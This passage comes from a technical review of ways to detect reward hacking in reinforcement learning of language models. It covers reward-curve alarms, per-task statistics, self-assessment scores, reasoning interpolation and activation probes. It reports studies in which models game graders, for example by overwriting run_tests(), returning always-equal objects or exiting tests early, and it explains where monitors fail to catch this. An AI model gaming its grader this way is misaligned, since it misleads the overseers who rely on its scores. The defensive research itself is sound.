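Early attempts are less reliable as a forecast of hacking. Phi never returned to rewriting on easier problems, so if it had made the same early attempts there, an alarm based on them would have been false. A low rate of early attempts isn't reassuring either, since Qwen3-4B attempted the exploit in only 0.09% of responses before training and later hacked in every run on the standard problems.

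### Sudden jumps

Mean reward jumps when an exploit spreads quickly. In the two-behaviour model with very large groups, the hack share rises from 10% to 50% in eight steps, so an alarm triggered by the jump would go off while the hack is taking over.

Ordinary learning also speeds up partway through. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, with no planted loophole. Mean training reward closely followed

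$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)(1+\omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting reward, $R_\infty$ the plateau and $\omega$ the speed of learning. This curve starts flat, is steepest at step $1/\omega$ and then levels off. If reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8 with $\omega=0.05$, it grows by about 0.003 per step at step 2 and 0.011 at step 20. An alarm that fires when growth triples would go off in this run.

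The shape of the rise can help separate the two cases. On the fitted curve, reward takes 7.3 times as long to complete 90% of its rise as to complete 10%. In the two-behaviour model, an exploit that starts at 0.1% reaches 10% at step 92 and 90% at step 108, which is only 1.2 times as long. However, a correct method that starts equally rare follows the same equation. A sharp rise after a long wait therefore shows that the policy has found a rare behaviour that earns more reward, but that behaviour might be a real skill. The comparison also requires the height of the plateau, which is unknown until the rise ends.

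Changes to the training setup cause jumps too. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero jumped at the step where its developers raised the response limit.

Concern about abrupt reward hacking goes back at least to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five of them lowered the true reward, four abruptly. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Small models learned to merge a car onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway could keep moving.

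Pan and colleagues found such transitions by comparing finished policies of different sizes, not successive steps of one run, and concluded that the transitions give little prior warning. Their results show that tests on a small model can fail to predict what a larger model will do, but provide little evidence about how many steps of warning a single run might give.

### Early saturation

Reward that plateaus unusually early may mean that the policy has found an exploit that always earns reward. It may also mean that the problems were easy or that the policy has learned all it can from them. A falling learning rate also flattens the curve, and Wong and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate in their runs.

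The height of the plateau is more informative than its timing. In Wu and Tang's experiments, the honestly trained models' solve rates correspond to mean rewards of at most about 0.96 for Phi and 0.70 for Llama, so a mean close to the maximum of 3.5 would be very hard to explain by honest work on those problems. However, this check detects hacking late. If a policy honestly solves 35% of problems and its engineers would doubt only a pass rate above 60%, hacks must make up a quarter of the batch before anyone becomes suspicious.

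Hacking can also level off at a rate low enough that the reward still looks plausible. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 2,000 example solutions, 5% of which cheated, before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B's hack rate then levelled off at about 19%, so hacking never took over and would not have pushed the reward close to its maximum on its own.

### Rising variance and unanimous groups

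The variance of a pass-or-fail reward over a batch depends only on the pass rate, so it can't provide an earlier warning than mean reward. It also rises when a policy improves from 20% to 35% without hacking, and it can fail to rise when hacking takes over. In the reconstructed Qwen run, the variance was 0.23 just before hacking broke out and 0.21 at onset.

Graded rewards don't have this fixed relationship, but their variance may be no more useful. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) tested mean reward, its standard deviation and KL divergence as signs of hacking in image generation. Human experts judged that hacking began at step 200. With 50 images per prompt, reward statistics differed so much between prompts that no common threshold worked. Comparing statistics for the same prompt at different steps didn't show which reward was responsible for the hacking.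 The researchers used these results to argue for their own detector, so they had little reason to look for better versions of the simple measures.

Reward variance within a group can fall to zero for several reasons. If each rollout passes independently with probability $R$, the $G$ rollouts in a group all pass or all fail with probability $R^G + (1-R)^G$.

| Pass rate | Unanimous groups of 4 | Unanimous groups of 16 |
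|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 85% |
| 20% | 41% | 3% |
| 50% | 13% | nearly 0% |
| 90% | 66% | 19% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% |

A policy produces unanimous groups if it hacks every problem, solves every problem or fails every problem. Ghosh and colleagues found that the share of unanimous groups grew during their ordinary mathematics runs, most visibly for the 7-billion-parameter model. They attribute this to policies settling on fewer distinct responses, although rising accuracy would have the same effect.

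Unanimity also comes too late to warn of takeover. With groups of 16 and equally difficult prompts, the pass rate must reach about 96% before half the groups are unanimous. Counting all-pass and all-fail groups separately at least distinguishes success of some kind from breakdown. Wong and colleagues saw breakdown in 12 of 670 runs, when responses collapsed and nearly every reward was close to the minimum. In one of these runs, which had no loophole, responses suddenly grew until all of them hit the length limit.

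### Two-peaked rewards

If some responses exploit a scorer and others don't, their scores might form two separate peaks. Hartigan's dip test checks for this. As *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a paper on a platform for multi-agent learning research, explains, the test finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the sample's cumulative distribution. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two, and a large dip is evidence against the null hypothesis of one peak. The paper describes the test as usable with at least 10 observations and comfortable with at least 16.

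Pass-or-fail rewards always look two-peaked to this test once both outcomes are reasonably common, because they take only two values. Their dip is half the share of the rarer outcome:

$$\text{dip} = \tfrac12\min(R,\,1-R)$$

At the start of the Qwen runs, when 20% of responses were correct and almost none were hacks, the dip was 0.10. With 256 responses, that is easily large enough to reject a single peak, so the alarm would have fired at step 1. Once hacking was nearly complete, almost every response passed and the dip fell to about 0.035. The test would therefore have given stronger warnings while the run was clean or partly hacked than when hacking was worst.

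Testing for two peaks makes more sense when scores are on a continuous scale, such as those from a reward model. Even then, a batch that mixes easy and hard prompts can have two peaks without any hacking. Testing each prompt separately avoids this but leaves only a handful of scores per test. Two groups of scores also form separate peaks only if they are far enough apart. If the groups are equally common and normally distributed with the same spread, their averages must differ by more than two standard deviations.

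An exploit that appears in only 1% of responses can shift the cumulative distribution by at most 0.01, which is too little for the test to detect in a batch of 256. If the exploit instead grows gradually in every response, as padding does, the single peak moves without splitting.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* applies the test to the final results of repeated runs, which is a better use for it here too. On the easier LeetCode problems, six of ten runs hacked and four didn't, so their average hack rate wouldn't describe any of them well.

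### Training progress against held-out progress

A policy that improves only in its training score should fall behind on problems outside the training set. Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a coupling ratio. Late in an ordinary run, reward approaches its plateau exponentially, so $-\log(R_\infty - R(t))$ rises in a straight line with slope $\lambda$. They estimate this slope separately for training reward and held-out reward over a moving window, and divide:

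$$\rho(t) = \frac{\lambda_{\text{held-out}}(t)}{|\lambda_{\text{train}}(t)|}$$

If training reward halves its distance to its plateau every 50 steps and held-out reward takes 200 steps to do the same, the ratio of the two times is 0.25. A ratio near 1 means the two rewards approach their plateaus at similar rates. Ghosh and colleagues interpret a fall towards zero as a sign of reward hacking.

They computed the ratio for the three models with groups of 4 and 16 rollouts, using two seeds per setting. With groups of 4, the ratio stayed below 1 throughout training for Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. The healthiest run, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and groups of 16, kept a ratio near 1 for the middle 80% of training.

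These results don't establish that the ratio detects hacking. The reward came from comparing the final answer with an answer key, and nobody identified an exploit. Memorising the training problems, which each run went through twice, would also slow held-out progress. With groups of 4, the fitted curve matched held-out reward poorly ($R^2$ of about 0.55 to 0.69), so the plateau estimates behind the low ratios are uncertain.

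The ratio would also be hard to use during a run. It requires both plateaus, which come from fitting the whole curve, and its window covers 45% of the held-out measurements. Late in training, the training slope approaches zero and the ratio has large, meaningless spikes.

A held-out set won't expose reward hacking if it uses the same faulty grader. The Qwen models carried their `run_tests()` exploit over to new problems, so their held-out reward would have risen along with their training reward, and the ratio could have stayed near 1. The comparison becomes useful when the held-out problems have a grader the policy can't overwrite. A falling solve rate on those problems is direct evidence of harm and leaves little need to estimate slopes.

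### Comparison with a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues proposed an anomaly-detection task, Polynomaly, for finding reward hacking without any measure of true reward. A detector receives one trusted policy, which people have judged acceptable, and classifies other policies as acceptable or problematic. Their detectors measured how differently the trusted policy and the policy being tested would act in the same situations, then took either the average or the range of that difference over a rollout.

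The benchmark had five tasks with 10 to 23 policies each. Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy looks more anomalous than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. The detector based on average Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 88.9% on one traffic task but 45.2% on the epidemic task. The detector based on the range of the Hellinger distance, another measure of difference, scored 88.1% on the epidemic task but 57.1% on a different traffic task. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and choosing the right one in advance would have required knowing what kind of hack to expect.

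## Hacks confined to a few tasks

The planted loopholes in coding runs worked on every problem in the training set. In a run that mixes many environments, an exploit may work on only a few tasks, for instance because one grader has a bug. The model can then use the exploit in every attempt at those tasks while batch averages barely change.

Suppose a run trains on 1,000 tasks, and the policy learns an exploit that raises its pass rate on ten of them from 0% to 100%. Mean reward over all tasks rises by 0.01. In a batch of 256 rollouts with a 50% pass rate, the sampling noise is 0.031, about three times that rise.

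The noise is usually larger than that, because the 256 rollouts come from only 16 tasks. If pass rates vary between tasks with variance $\tau^2$, and the average variance within a task is $w$, then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{16} + \frac{w}{256}}$$

If the policy always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, $\tau^2$ is 0.25 and $w$ is zero. The standard error is then 0.125, more than twelve times the rise.

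The change is clear within each of the ten tasks, where none of the 16 rollouts pass at one visit and all 16 pass at the next. If the pass rate hadn't changed, the chance of all 16 passes falling in the second visit would be $1/\binom{32}{16}$, about one in 600 million.

### How often training returns to a task

Plotting a pass rate for every task takes no extra rollouts, but each curve has very few points. Wong and colleagues trained on 992 problems with 16 per step, so one pass through the data took 62 steps. Each problem came up only six or seven times in a 400-step run. An alarm that compares a problem's pass rate with the one from its previous visit can't fire before step 63. In *Steering RL Training*, hacking took over by about step 100, when most problems would have had only one or two points.

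If an exploit already dominates ten of 1,000 tasks, a shuffled pass through all the tasks reaches the first of those ten after about six steps on average. Any particular task takes much longer to come up a second time.

A team can shorten that wait by sampling a fixed panel of tasks more often. Generating 16 rollouts for each of 50 tasks every 20 steps increases the number of rollouts by about 16%. But a random panel of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of the ten exploited tasks, so a panel is better at detecting an exploit that spreads than one that stays confined to a few tasks.

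### The price of checking every task

With a 1% false-alarm rate per task, checking 1,000 tasks gives about ten false alarms per pass even if nothing has changed. If there are also ten real hacks, half of the alarms are false. A 400-step run like those above would produce more than 50 false alarms.

Controlling the false discovery rate limits the share of alarms that are false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey of methods for detecting changes in many data streams, defines this rate as the expected ratio of false detections to all detections so far.

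The standard method for a single round of tests is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It starts with a p-value for each task, which is the probability of a jump at least as large as the observed one if the task's pass rate had not changed. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

It then flags the $k$ tasks with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, at most a fraction $q$ of the flagged tasks are false alarms on average.

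The threshold is less strict when the pass rates of many tasks jump together. The table shows how many of 16 rollouts must pass to trigger an alarm on one of 1,000 tasks if none passed at the previous visit.

| Rule | Threshold for the p-value | Passes needed out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% false-alarm rate per task | 0.01 | 6 |
| False discovery rate of 10%, ten tasks jump equally | 0.001 | 9 |
| False discovery rate of 10%, one task jumps | 0.0001 | 11 |

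Controlling the rate over a whole run is harder than controlling it in one pass. If nothing changes during a run, every alarm is false, so the probability of raising even one must stay below the limit. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* explains that this can slow the detection of late changes, because the threshold has risen by then. A hack that begins at step 300 would therefore need stronger evidence than one at step 70.

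*Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (2013) also controls missed hacks by limiting the expected share of "no change" verdicts that are wrong. Its test statistic for each stream only has to meet error limits for that stream, so a team could design the test for each task separately.

None of these procedures distinguishes a hack from real learning. In the reconstructed Qwen run, the share of correct answers rose from 20% to 35% before hacking broke out. If the policy solved each problem either always or never, the pass rate would have jumped on about 150 of the 992 problems because of real learning. Ten exploited tasks would account for only 6% of the alarms, and the rest would be correct detections of a change in pass rate.

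### Comparing tasks with similar ones

It is more useful to check whether performance on a task or group of tasks has improved more than performance on similar ones. Tasks from the same environment, with similar difficulty and past pass rates, show how much improvement to expect from ordinary learning.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 tasks had no passes in their last three visits, and ordinary learning typically lifts 2% of such tasks above a 50% pass rate in each epoch. That would produce about eight jumps per epoch. If the model also learns to exploit ten other tasks in this group, the count rises to 18. Chance alone would produce a count that high about once in 600 epochs.

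If all ten tasks come from one environment that contains 40 of the 400, the evidence is much stronger. Ordinary learning should produce 0.8 jumps there on average, and the chance of ten or more is about one in 70 million. At a 1% false alarm rate, testing 20 environments instead of 1,000 tasks also cuts the expected number of false alarms per pass from ten to 0.2.

These probabilities assume that tasks improve independently. But a policy may learn one technique that solves a whole family of problems, so legitimate jumps will also cluster, and the false-alarm rate will be higher than calculated. Flagging an environment shows which responses to read, but someone still has to read them.

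Task difficulty has to be estimated without the current policy, because the exploit changes that policy's pass rate. For their main environment, Deng and colleagues sampled the starting policy 1,024 times on each problem. That is about a million rollouts, ten times as many as a 400-step run generates, but a team needs to do it only once per starting policy. Far fewer samples would be enough to sort tasks into a few difficulty groups.

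Even grouped pass rates can miss an exploit on a task that the policy already solves. If the policy solves a task in 95% of rollouts and then switches to an exploit, the pass rate hardly moves, so an alarm based on jumps can only find exploits on tasks that the policy used to fail.

### Records from 325 coding runs

Testing an alarm for individual tasks requires runs in which every rollout is labeled. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 such runs for *SimHack*, covering 33 training recipes, two sizes of Qwen3 model and more than 19.3 million rollouts. Of these runs, 305 used the `run_tests()` loophole, and the other 20 used problems whose example tests were visible in the prompt. The team plans to release the dataset.

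One definition of onset is the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. An exploit confined to ten of 1,000 tasks would never meet this definition, because the exploit can appear in only about 1% of rollouts.

Whether the rule declares onset also depends on which problems are in the batch. Suppose the policy always hacks 40% of the problems and never hacks the rest. With 16 problems per step, hacked problems make up at least half of the batch in 28% of steps, so the rule would probably declare onset within a few steps. If the policy instead hacked 40% of its attempts at every problem, the hacked share would reach half in less than 0.1% of batches. Some of the recipes also sort problems by their initial hacking rate, so the measured share depends on the order as well as the policy.

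Onset varied a lot between seeds. Deng and colleagues repeatedly split ten runs of the same recipe into two sets of five and compared their median onsets. The medians differed by 9% on average when easy problems came first, and by 45% when the problems most prone to hacking came last. For one recipe with a lower learning rate, the difference was exactly zero, probably because no run reached half and runs without an onset are assigned the final step.

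One possible reason the initial hacking rate did not determine onset is that an average rate doesn't show how hacks are spread across problems. A policy that hacks 0.1% of the time on each of 1,000 problems has the same average rate as one that always hacks a single problem and never hacks the others. GRPO can reinforce the first policy's occasional hacks, but it can't reinforce the second's, because every rollout for the hacked problem earns the same reward.

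A separate coefficient for the spread of hacking between every pair of 992 problems would require nearly a million numbers. The *SimHack* simulator instead learns two short vectors for each problem, $u_j$ for the effect that hacking on problem $j$ has elsewhere and $v_i$ for how strongly problem $i$ responds. A hack on problem $j$ with advantage $a$ then shifts the hacking logit on problem $i$ in proportion to

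$$a\,(v_i\cdot u_j)$$

In the environment with visible tests, a sampled response to the problem ranked just below the grid-colouring one returned its input unchanged for every number except 1. The next response reversed a list of strings and joined them. Deng and colleagues describe all three as shortcuts or hard-coding, but without the visible tests the last one could pass for an ordinary wrong answer.

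A team that trains repeatedly on the same problems could sample the highest-ranked ones more often and watch them for early hacks. The estimates come from runs where hacking has already occurred, so they don't help with an exploit that nobody has seen.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose among prompt orders before training. The four orders they selected delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four baseline orders.

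### Where hacks cluster

Tests of finished models show that hacks can be much more common on some tasks than on others. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reported that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a small suite of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on HCAST, a larger suite made up mostly of software tasks. An average over all these runs would depend mostly on how many came from each suite.

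Hacks can be even more concentrated within a suite. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project, a language-model judge flagged hacking in all ten of o3's runs on one RE-Bench task. Changing the instructions lowered the count to three in ten, so a task's hacking rate can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded.

Hacks can also be concentrated in badly specified tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward hacking benchmark, separates 145 unambiguous problems from nine ambiguous ones. All three proprietary agents it examined hacked some unambiguous problems, but hacking was far more common on the ambiguous ones. An agent that hacked all nine ambiguous problems and nothing else would have an overall hacking rate of only 6%.

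Hack rates also vary by type of exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models text games with a simulated file system that contained planted exploits. On average, models exploited a bug in the game's source code in 34.8% of trials and read a hidden solution in 12.7%. In two-player games, they read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% of trials and tried to alter them in 3.8%. One model, GLM-5.1, read the opponent's instructions in 60% of trials but tried to alter them in 5.7%. A monitor that grouped tasks only by game would mix these different rates.

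Whether a hack stays confined during training depends partly on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

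This fits with the group's reinforcement learning runs on Qwen models, where the models learned to hack very slowly if at all. Hacking spread quickly in the `run_tests()` experiments, which also used Qwen models, but every problem there had the same loophole, and a model can learn to use one exploit across many problems without learning to use other kinds.

EleutherAI proposes testing "canaries", easily hackable problems placed in an evaluation set, as a way to monitor for emerging hacking. Canaries should work better for a model like GPT-OSS 20B, whose hacking generalizes to new exploits. A model that learns only one narrow exploit might not hack any of the canaries.

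Each problem in the set also has a secure grader, so hacking shows up directly as a difference between the two graders' scores. But many of the differences in the reinforcement learning runs came from real attempts at a solution that had bugs and still passed weak tests. An alarm on this difference would therefore also flag weak tests, which are worth fixing anyway.

### Whether hacks start on unsolved tasks

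GRPO's large advantage for a lone success suggests that exploits should grow first on tasks the policy fails. Several experiments support this indirectly.

In the coding runs of Wong and colleagues, easier problems made hacking less frequent even when monitors penalised suspected hacks. Their medical environment ties hacking to failure more directly, because the policy receives a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The exploit therefore increases the reward only when the policy can't find the right answer. Half of the questions contain a correct suggestion and can't be exploited, so averaging over all questions halves the apparent hack rate.

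Prime Intellect made its official writing task harder by banning words that contain the letter "v". With the ban, the policy more readily adopted "silver", the word that earned the hidden bonus, even though it contains a "v". Prime Intellect attributes this to the ban limiting how far the official score could rise, which left the bonus as the main way to improve.

Roth and colleagues varied difficulty directly by allowing fewer guesses in *Wordle*, adding disks to the *Tower of Hanoi* and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more. Across five levels, the hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and games. In *Breaking Bad* (2026), a Gemma model given competitive programming problems solved them honestly in preliminary runs and never called a planted function that returned the answer. These tests used finished models, so they show when a model chooses an exploit it can already use, but not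 where training first reinforces one.

Hacks can also be more difficult to carry out on harder tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on two coding benchmarks and found lower hack rates on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval, a difference they attribute to this difficulty. The highest rate on LeetCode was 14% of the responses that passed the visible tests.

Whether a model hacks a task may depend more on how hard the exploit is relative to the task than on how hard the task is alone. Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised leaked answers as short calculations, such as 3×3+3 in place of 12, and the policy took longer to learn the exploit. They argue that a model hacks when the loophole is easier to find than the real solution. A grader bug that takes one line to exploit could then appear first on moderately difficult tasks, while a complicated exploit might never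 appear on the hardest ones.

Deng and colleagues recorded each problem's solve rate before training and every labelled hack during it. For their two loopholes, a researcher could use these records to determine whether the first problems on which training reinforced a hack were ones the starting policy rarely solved. The comparison would need to account for problem order, since a hack can only appear on a problem that training has already reached.

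## Warnings read from reasoning, activations and induced exploits

Records for individual tasks and batch averages both change only after the policy has started producing exploits. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given rollout, a 400-step run with 256 rollouts per step has about a 10% chance of sampling it at least once. Even if its probability rose a hundredfold, it would appear only about once every 40 steps.

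GRPO can't reinforce an exploit the model never samples, so a rise this early would have to come from generalisation, for instance from easier exploits or a growing habit of reasoning about the grader. Researchers have looked for such a tendency by questioning the model, starting its reasoning for it, and reading its internal activations. Log-based detectors don't need this access to the model, but they can only use what the run recorded.

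### Asking the policy about exploits

Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO and graded it with an incomplete set of tests. The grader had three loopholes: a solution could return an object that compares as equal to everything, end the test program early, or add a file that changes how the tests run. The prompts did not mention these loopholes. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and under 10% on the complete ones.

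The ability they set out to measure is PRIME, short for Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy a problem with a finished solution and asked three questions:

- **Correctness self-assessment:** does this solution solve the intended problem?
- **Proxy recognition:** would a limited evaluator, such as an incomplete test suite, accept it?
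- **Exploit reasoning:** is there a concrete way it could pass the evaluator while failing the task?

The policy received no test results. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5, and their pass-or-fail verdicts matched those of human annotators on 92% of audited examples. The solutions stayed the same throughout the run, so a change in the scores reflects a change in the policy. The combined PRIME score is the share of known hacks for which all three answers score at least 4.

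The scoring guide gives credit for clear, specific answers whether or not they are right, so a policy that confidently explains why a hack is correct can do well on the first question. This probably happened early in training, because at step 40 the policy's reasoning treated 82% of known hacks as correct solutions. By step 200 that figure was 14%, and in 74% of cases the policy acknowledged that the output was wrong.

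The three abilities appeared in the same order as the questions. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164, after true performance had peaked near step 100.

| Signal | Step at which it crossed its threshold | Lead over sustained hacking | Timing against the downturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 27 | 137 steps | 73 steps before |
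| Proxy recognition | 47 | 117 steps | 53 steps before |
| Exploit reasoning | 103 | 61 steps | 3 steps after |
| Combined score | 124 | 40 steps | 24 steps after |

The combined score crossed its threshold 40 steps before hacking became common, but true performance had already been falling for 24 steps. Only the first two signals preceded both events, and they are the least specific to hacking, because a policy that is learning to program without hacking should also get better at judging solutions and predicting what tests will catch. Beigi and colleagues call the combined score's threshold of 0.35 descriptive and say that nearby thresholds give the same order.

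### Forecasts at low hack rates

To test whether the score adds anything to the current hack rate, Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and sorted them by both measures. The table shows the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Combined PRIME score now | Hack rate now under 5% | Hack rate now 5–15% | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
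| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hacked almost never but had a high score went on to hack more than checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score. This is the best evidence so far that measuring the policy can reveal hacking before it shows up in rollouts.

However, Beigi and colleagues used only the current hack rate as a baseline, not entropy, KL divergence or the step number. PRIME scores rise during training, so among checkpoints with little hacking, the high-scoring ones were probably later in their runs and closer to the onset. If every run reaches onset at about the same step, the step number would forecast it just as well. Beigi and colleagues also don't state how many runs the 200 checkpoints came from, and checkpoints from the same run aren't independent evidence.

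The score also predicted how soon sustained hacking would begin. Hacking began within about 20 steps at a score of 0.55, within about 40 at 0.35, and after more than 60 at 0.15. But an honest model also scores roughly 0.15, so that score can't distinguish a run that will hack later from one that won't.

A high PRIME score doesn't always mean that hacking will follow. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copy on the complete tests. The copy's hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed near 0.73, which would have kept triggering an alarm based on the score.

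When they restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, about 7.5 times as fast as the first time. They took this as a sign that the policy had retained what it learned about the grader. But the remaining 3% of hacks could alone explain much of the speed. In the two-behaviour model with very large groups, an exploit that starts at 3% reaches 25% about seven times as fast as one that starts at 0.1%.

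The score predicted hacking better when Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes. The policy shifted its hacking to the remaining loophole, and its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before it used the exploit more.

A threshold from one model may not suit another. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters finished with a PRIME score of 0.82 and a hack rate of 48%, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model finished with a lower score, 0.78, but a higher hack rate, 65%. The method also involves asking about known hacks, so a team has to collect examples before the run or take them from an earlier one.

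### Starting the policy's reasoning for it

EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of exploits too rare to sample. Its method, which it calls reasoning interpolation (2026), has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on coding problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between. This copy is the donor.
2. Have the donor solve problems with reasoning. In EleutherAI's experiment, about 34% of its attempts were successful exploits, and the reasoning usually showed an intention to exploit the grader.
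3. Insert the first few words of that reasoning at the start of the original model's reasoning, then let the original model finish the response.
4. Count the exploits, and correct for how unlikely the original model was to begin that way by itself.

The correction in the last step is importance sampling. For $m$ attempts at a problem,

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

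where $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is an exploit and 0 otherwise, and $p(y_i)$ and $q(y_i)$ are the probabilities that the original model and the donor give to the inserted opening $y_i$.

Suppose the donor uses a certain opening half the time and the original model uses it once in 100,000 responses. After that opening, the original model exploits the grader 20% of the time. The probability of an exploit by this route is therefore two in a million, and ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 responses to find one. With the donor's openings, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success has a weight of 0.00002, so the estimate is also two in a million.

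The original model assigned much higher probability to openings from a donor in the same family than to the alternatives. Five-word openings from that donor had an average log-probability of −15.8, compared with −44.5 for openings from a Qwen donor and −28.8 for ones Claude wrote on request. With 100 words, openings from the related donor induced exploits in 18.6% of attempts, compared with 3.8% for the Qwen donor's and 0.9% for Claude's.

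EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B as the model learned to exploit flawed graders, and compared the estimates with exploit rates from ordinary sampling.

| Training step | Estimated exploits per million responses | Measured exploits per million responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 100 | 1,100,000 | 440,000 |

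Up to step 15, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They were also very noisy, because each early estimate depended on one to ten successful exploits. Between steps 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. By step 100, the estimate exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a true rate.

The estimates are low mainly because most early exploits didn't begin with reasoning about exploits. EleutherAI searched the reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in 62.5% of 56 exploits at step 15, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits at step 44. The early exploits looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to produce code that exploited the grader. The donor rarely begins with ordinary reasoning like that, so importance sampling misses these exploits. In the example above, if the original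 model also exploited the grader by accident in 0.03% of responses, the estimate would be about 150 times too low.

### Predicting which exploits will emerge

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates for each type of exploit over the first few checkpoints and used the slope to predict whether the model would ever use that exploit in more than 10% of responses. It did in 6 of the 16 cases (the positives) and did not in the other 10 (the negatives). AUC, also called AUROC, is the share of positive–negative pairs that a predictor ranks correctly.

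| Predictor | AUC, data up to about step 5 | AUC, data up to about step 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning interpolation | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Openings from an unrelated donor | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

EleutherAI calls this prediction task too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from control models trained on unrelated data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that weren't. A predictor that could do only that, and guessed at random between exploit types within the exploit-trained model, would have an AUC of 0.90, because it would rank 48 of the 60 positive–negative pairs correctly, plus half of the other 12.

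The perfect score at the second cutoff is slightly better evidence, because it required ranking all six exploits that became common above the two that never did. A random ordering would do this 1 time in 28.

EleutherAI trained all the models in this test by supervised fine-tuning on examples, not by reinforcement learning. It chose fine-tuning because this allowed many more experiments, gave smoother learning curves and avoided problems with its reinforcement learning software. Fine-tuning on exploits makes them more likely from the first step, but reinforcement learning can run for a long time before a rare exploit earns its first reward.

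The comparison also omitted how fast the exploit rate was rising under ordinary sampling, where it had already gone from 0.03% to 0.45% by step 15. Reasoning interpolation would be most valuable for exploits that ordinary sampling can't find. Four types were like this, appearing in no sample before step 25. The estimates for those types were nonzero from the start and came within about 20% of the measured rate at step 25, but before that they had swung by factors of hundreds or more. A team using the method in a real run would need to guess the exploit in advance, because it has to train the donor on examples.

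### Reading activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe computes a score as a weighted sum of these numbers, so running it on every token takes little computation.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Falcon models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary instructions and examples of reward hacking. Their monitor passes the models' activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them as features, only a few of which are active at once. A linear classifier then scores each token, and the monitor averages the scores over the response.

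The monitor was trained only on activations from models fine-tuned on all ordinary or all hacking data, then tested on models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two. Measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, its F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.91 for models with just 5% hacking data. This suggests that activations can reveal a weak tendency to hack. But the monitor's training labels showed which model produced the activations, not whether a response was a hack, so it could have learned other differences between the two datasets.

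The study's "early" signals appear early in a response, not necessarily early in training. For Llama, the score was highest near the start of the reasoning, while for Qwen it rose towards the end. Exploits were likewise rarely mentioned in the first half of the reasoning from EleutherAI's Qwen donor. A monitor that checks only the first few hundred words could therefore work on one model family and fail on another.

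Wong and colleagues used activation probes during reinforcement learning to identify suspected hacks so that training could penalise or exclude them. They trained the main probes on data from other tasks and set the threshold to flag 5% of honest responses in a validation set. That rate is reasonable for an intervention but high for an early warning. If hacks make up 1% of responses and the probe catches 90% of them, it would flag about two hacks and 13 honest responses in a batch of 256.

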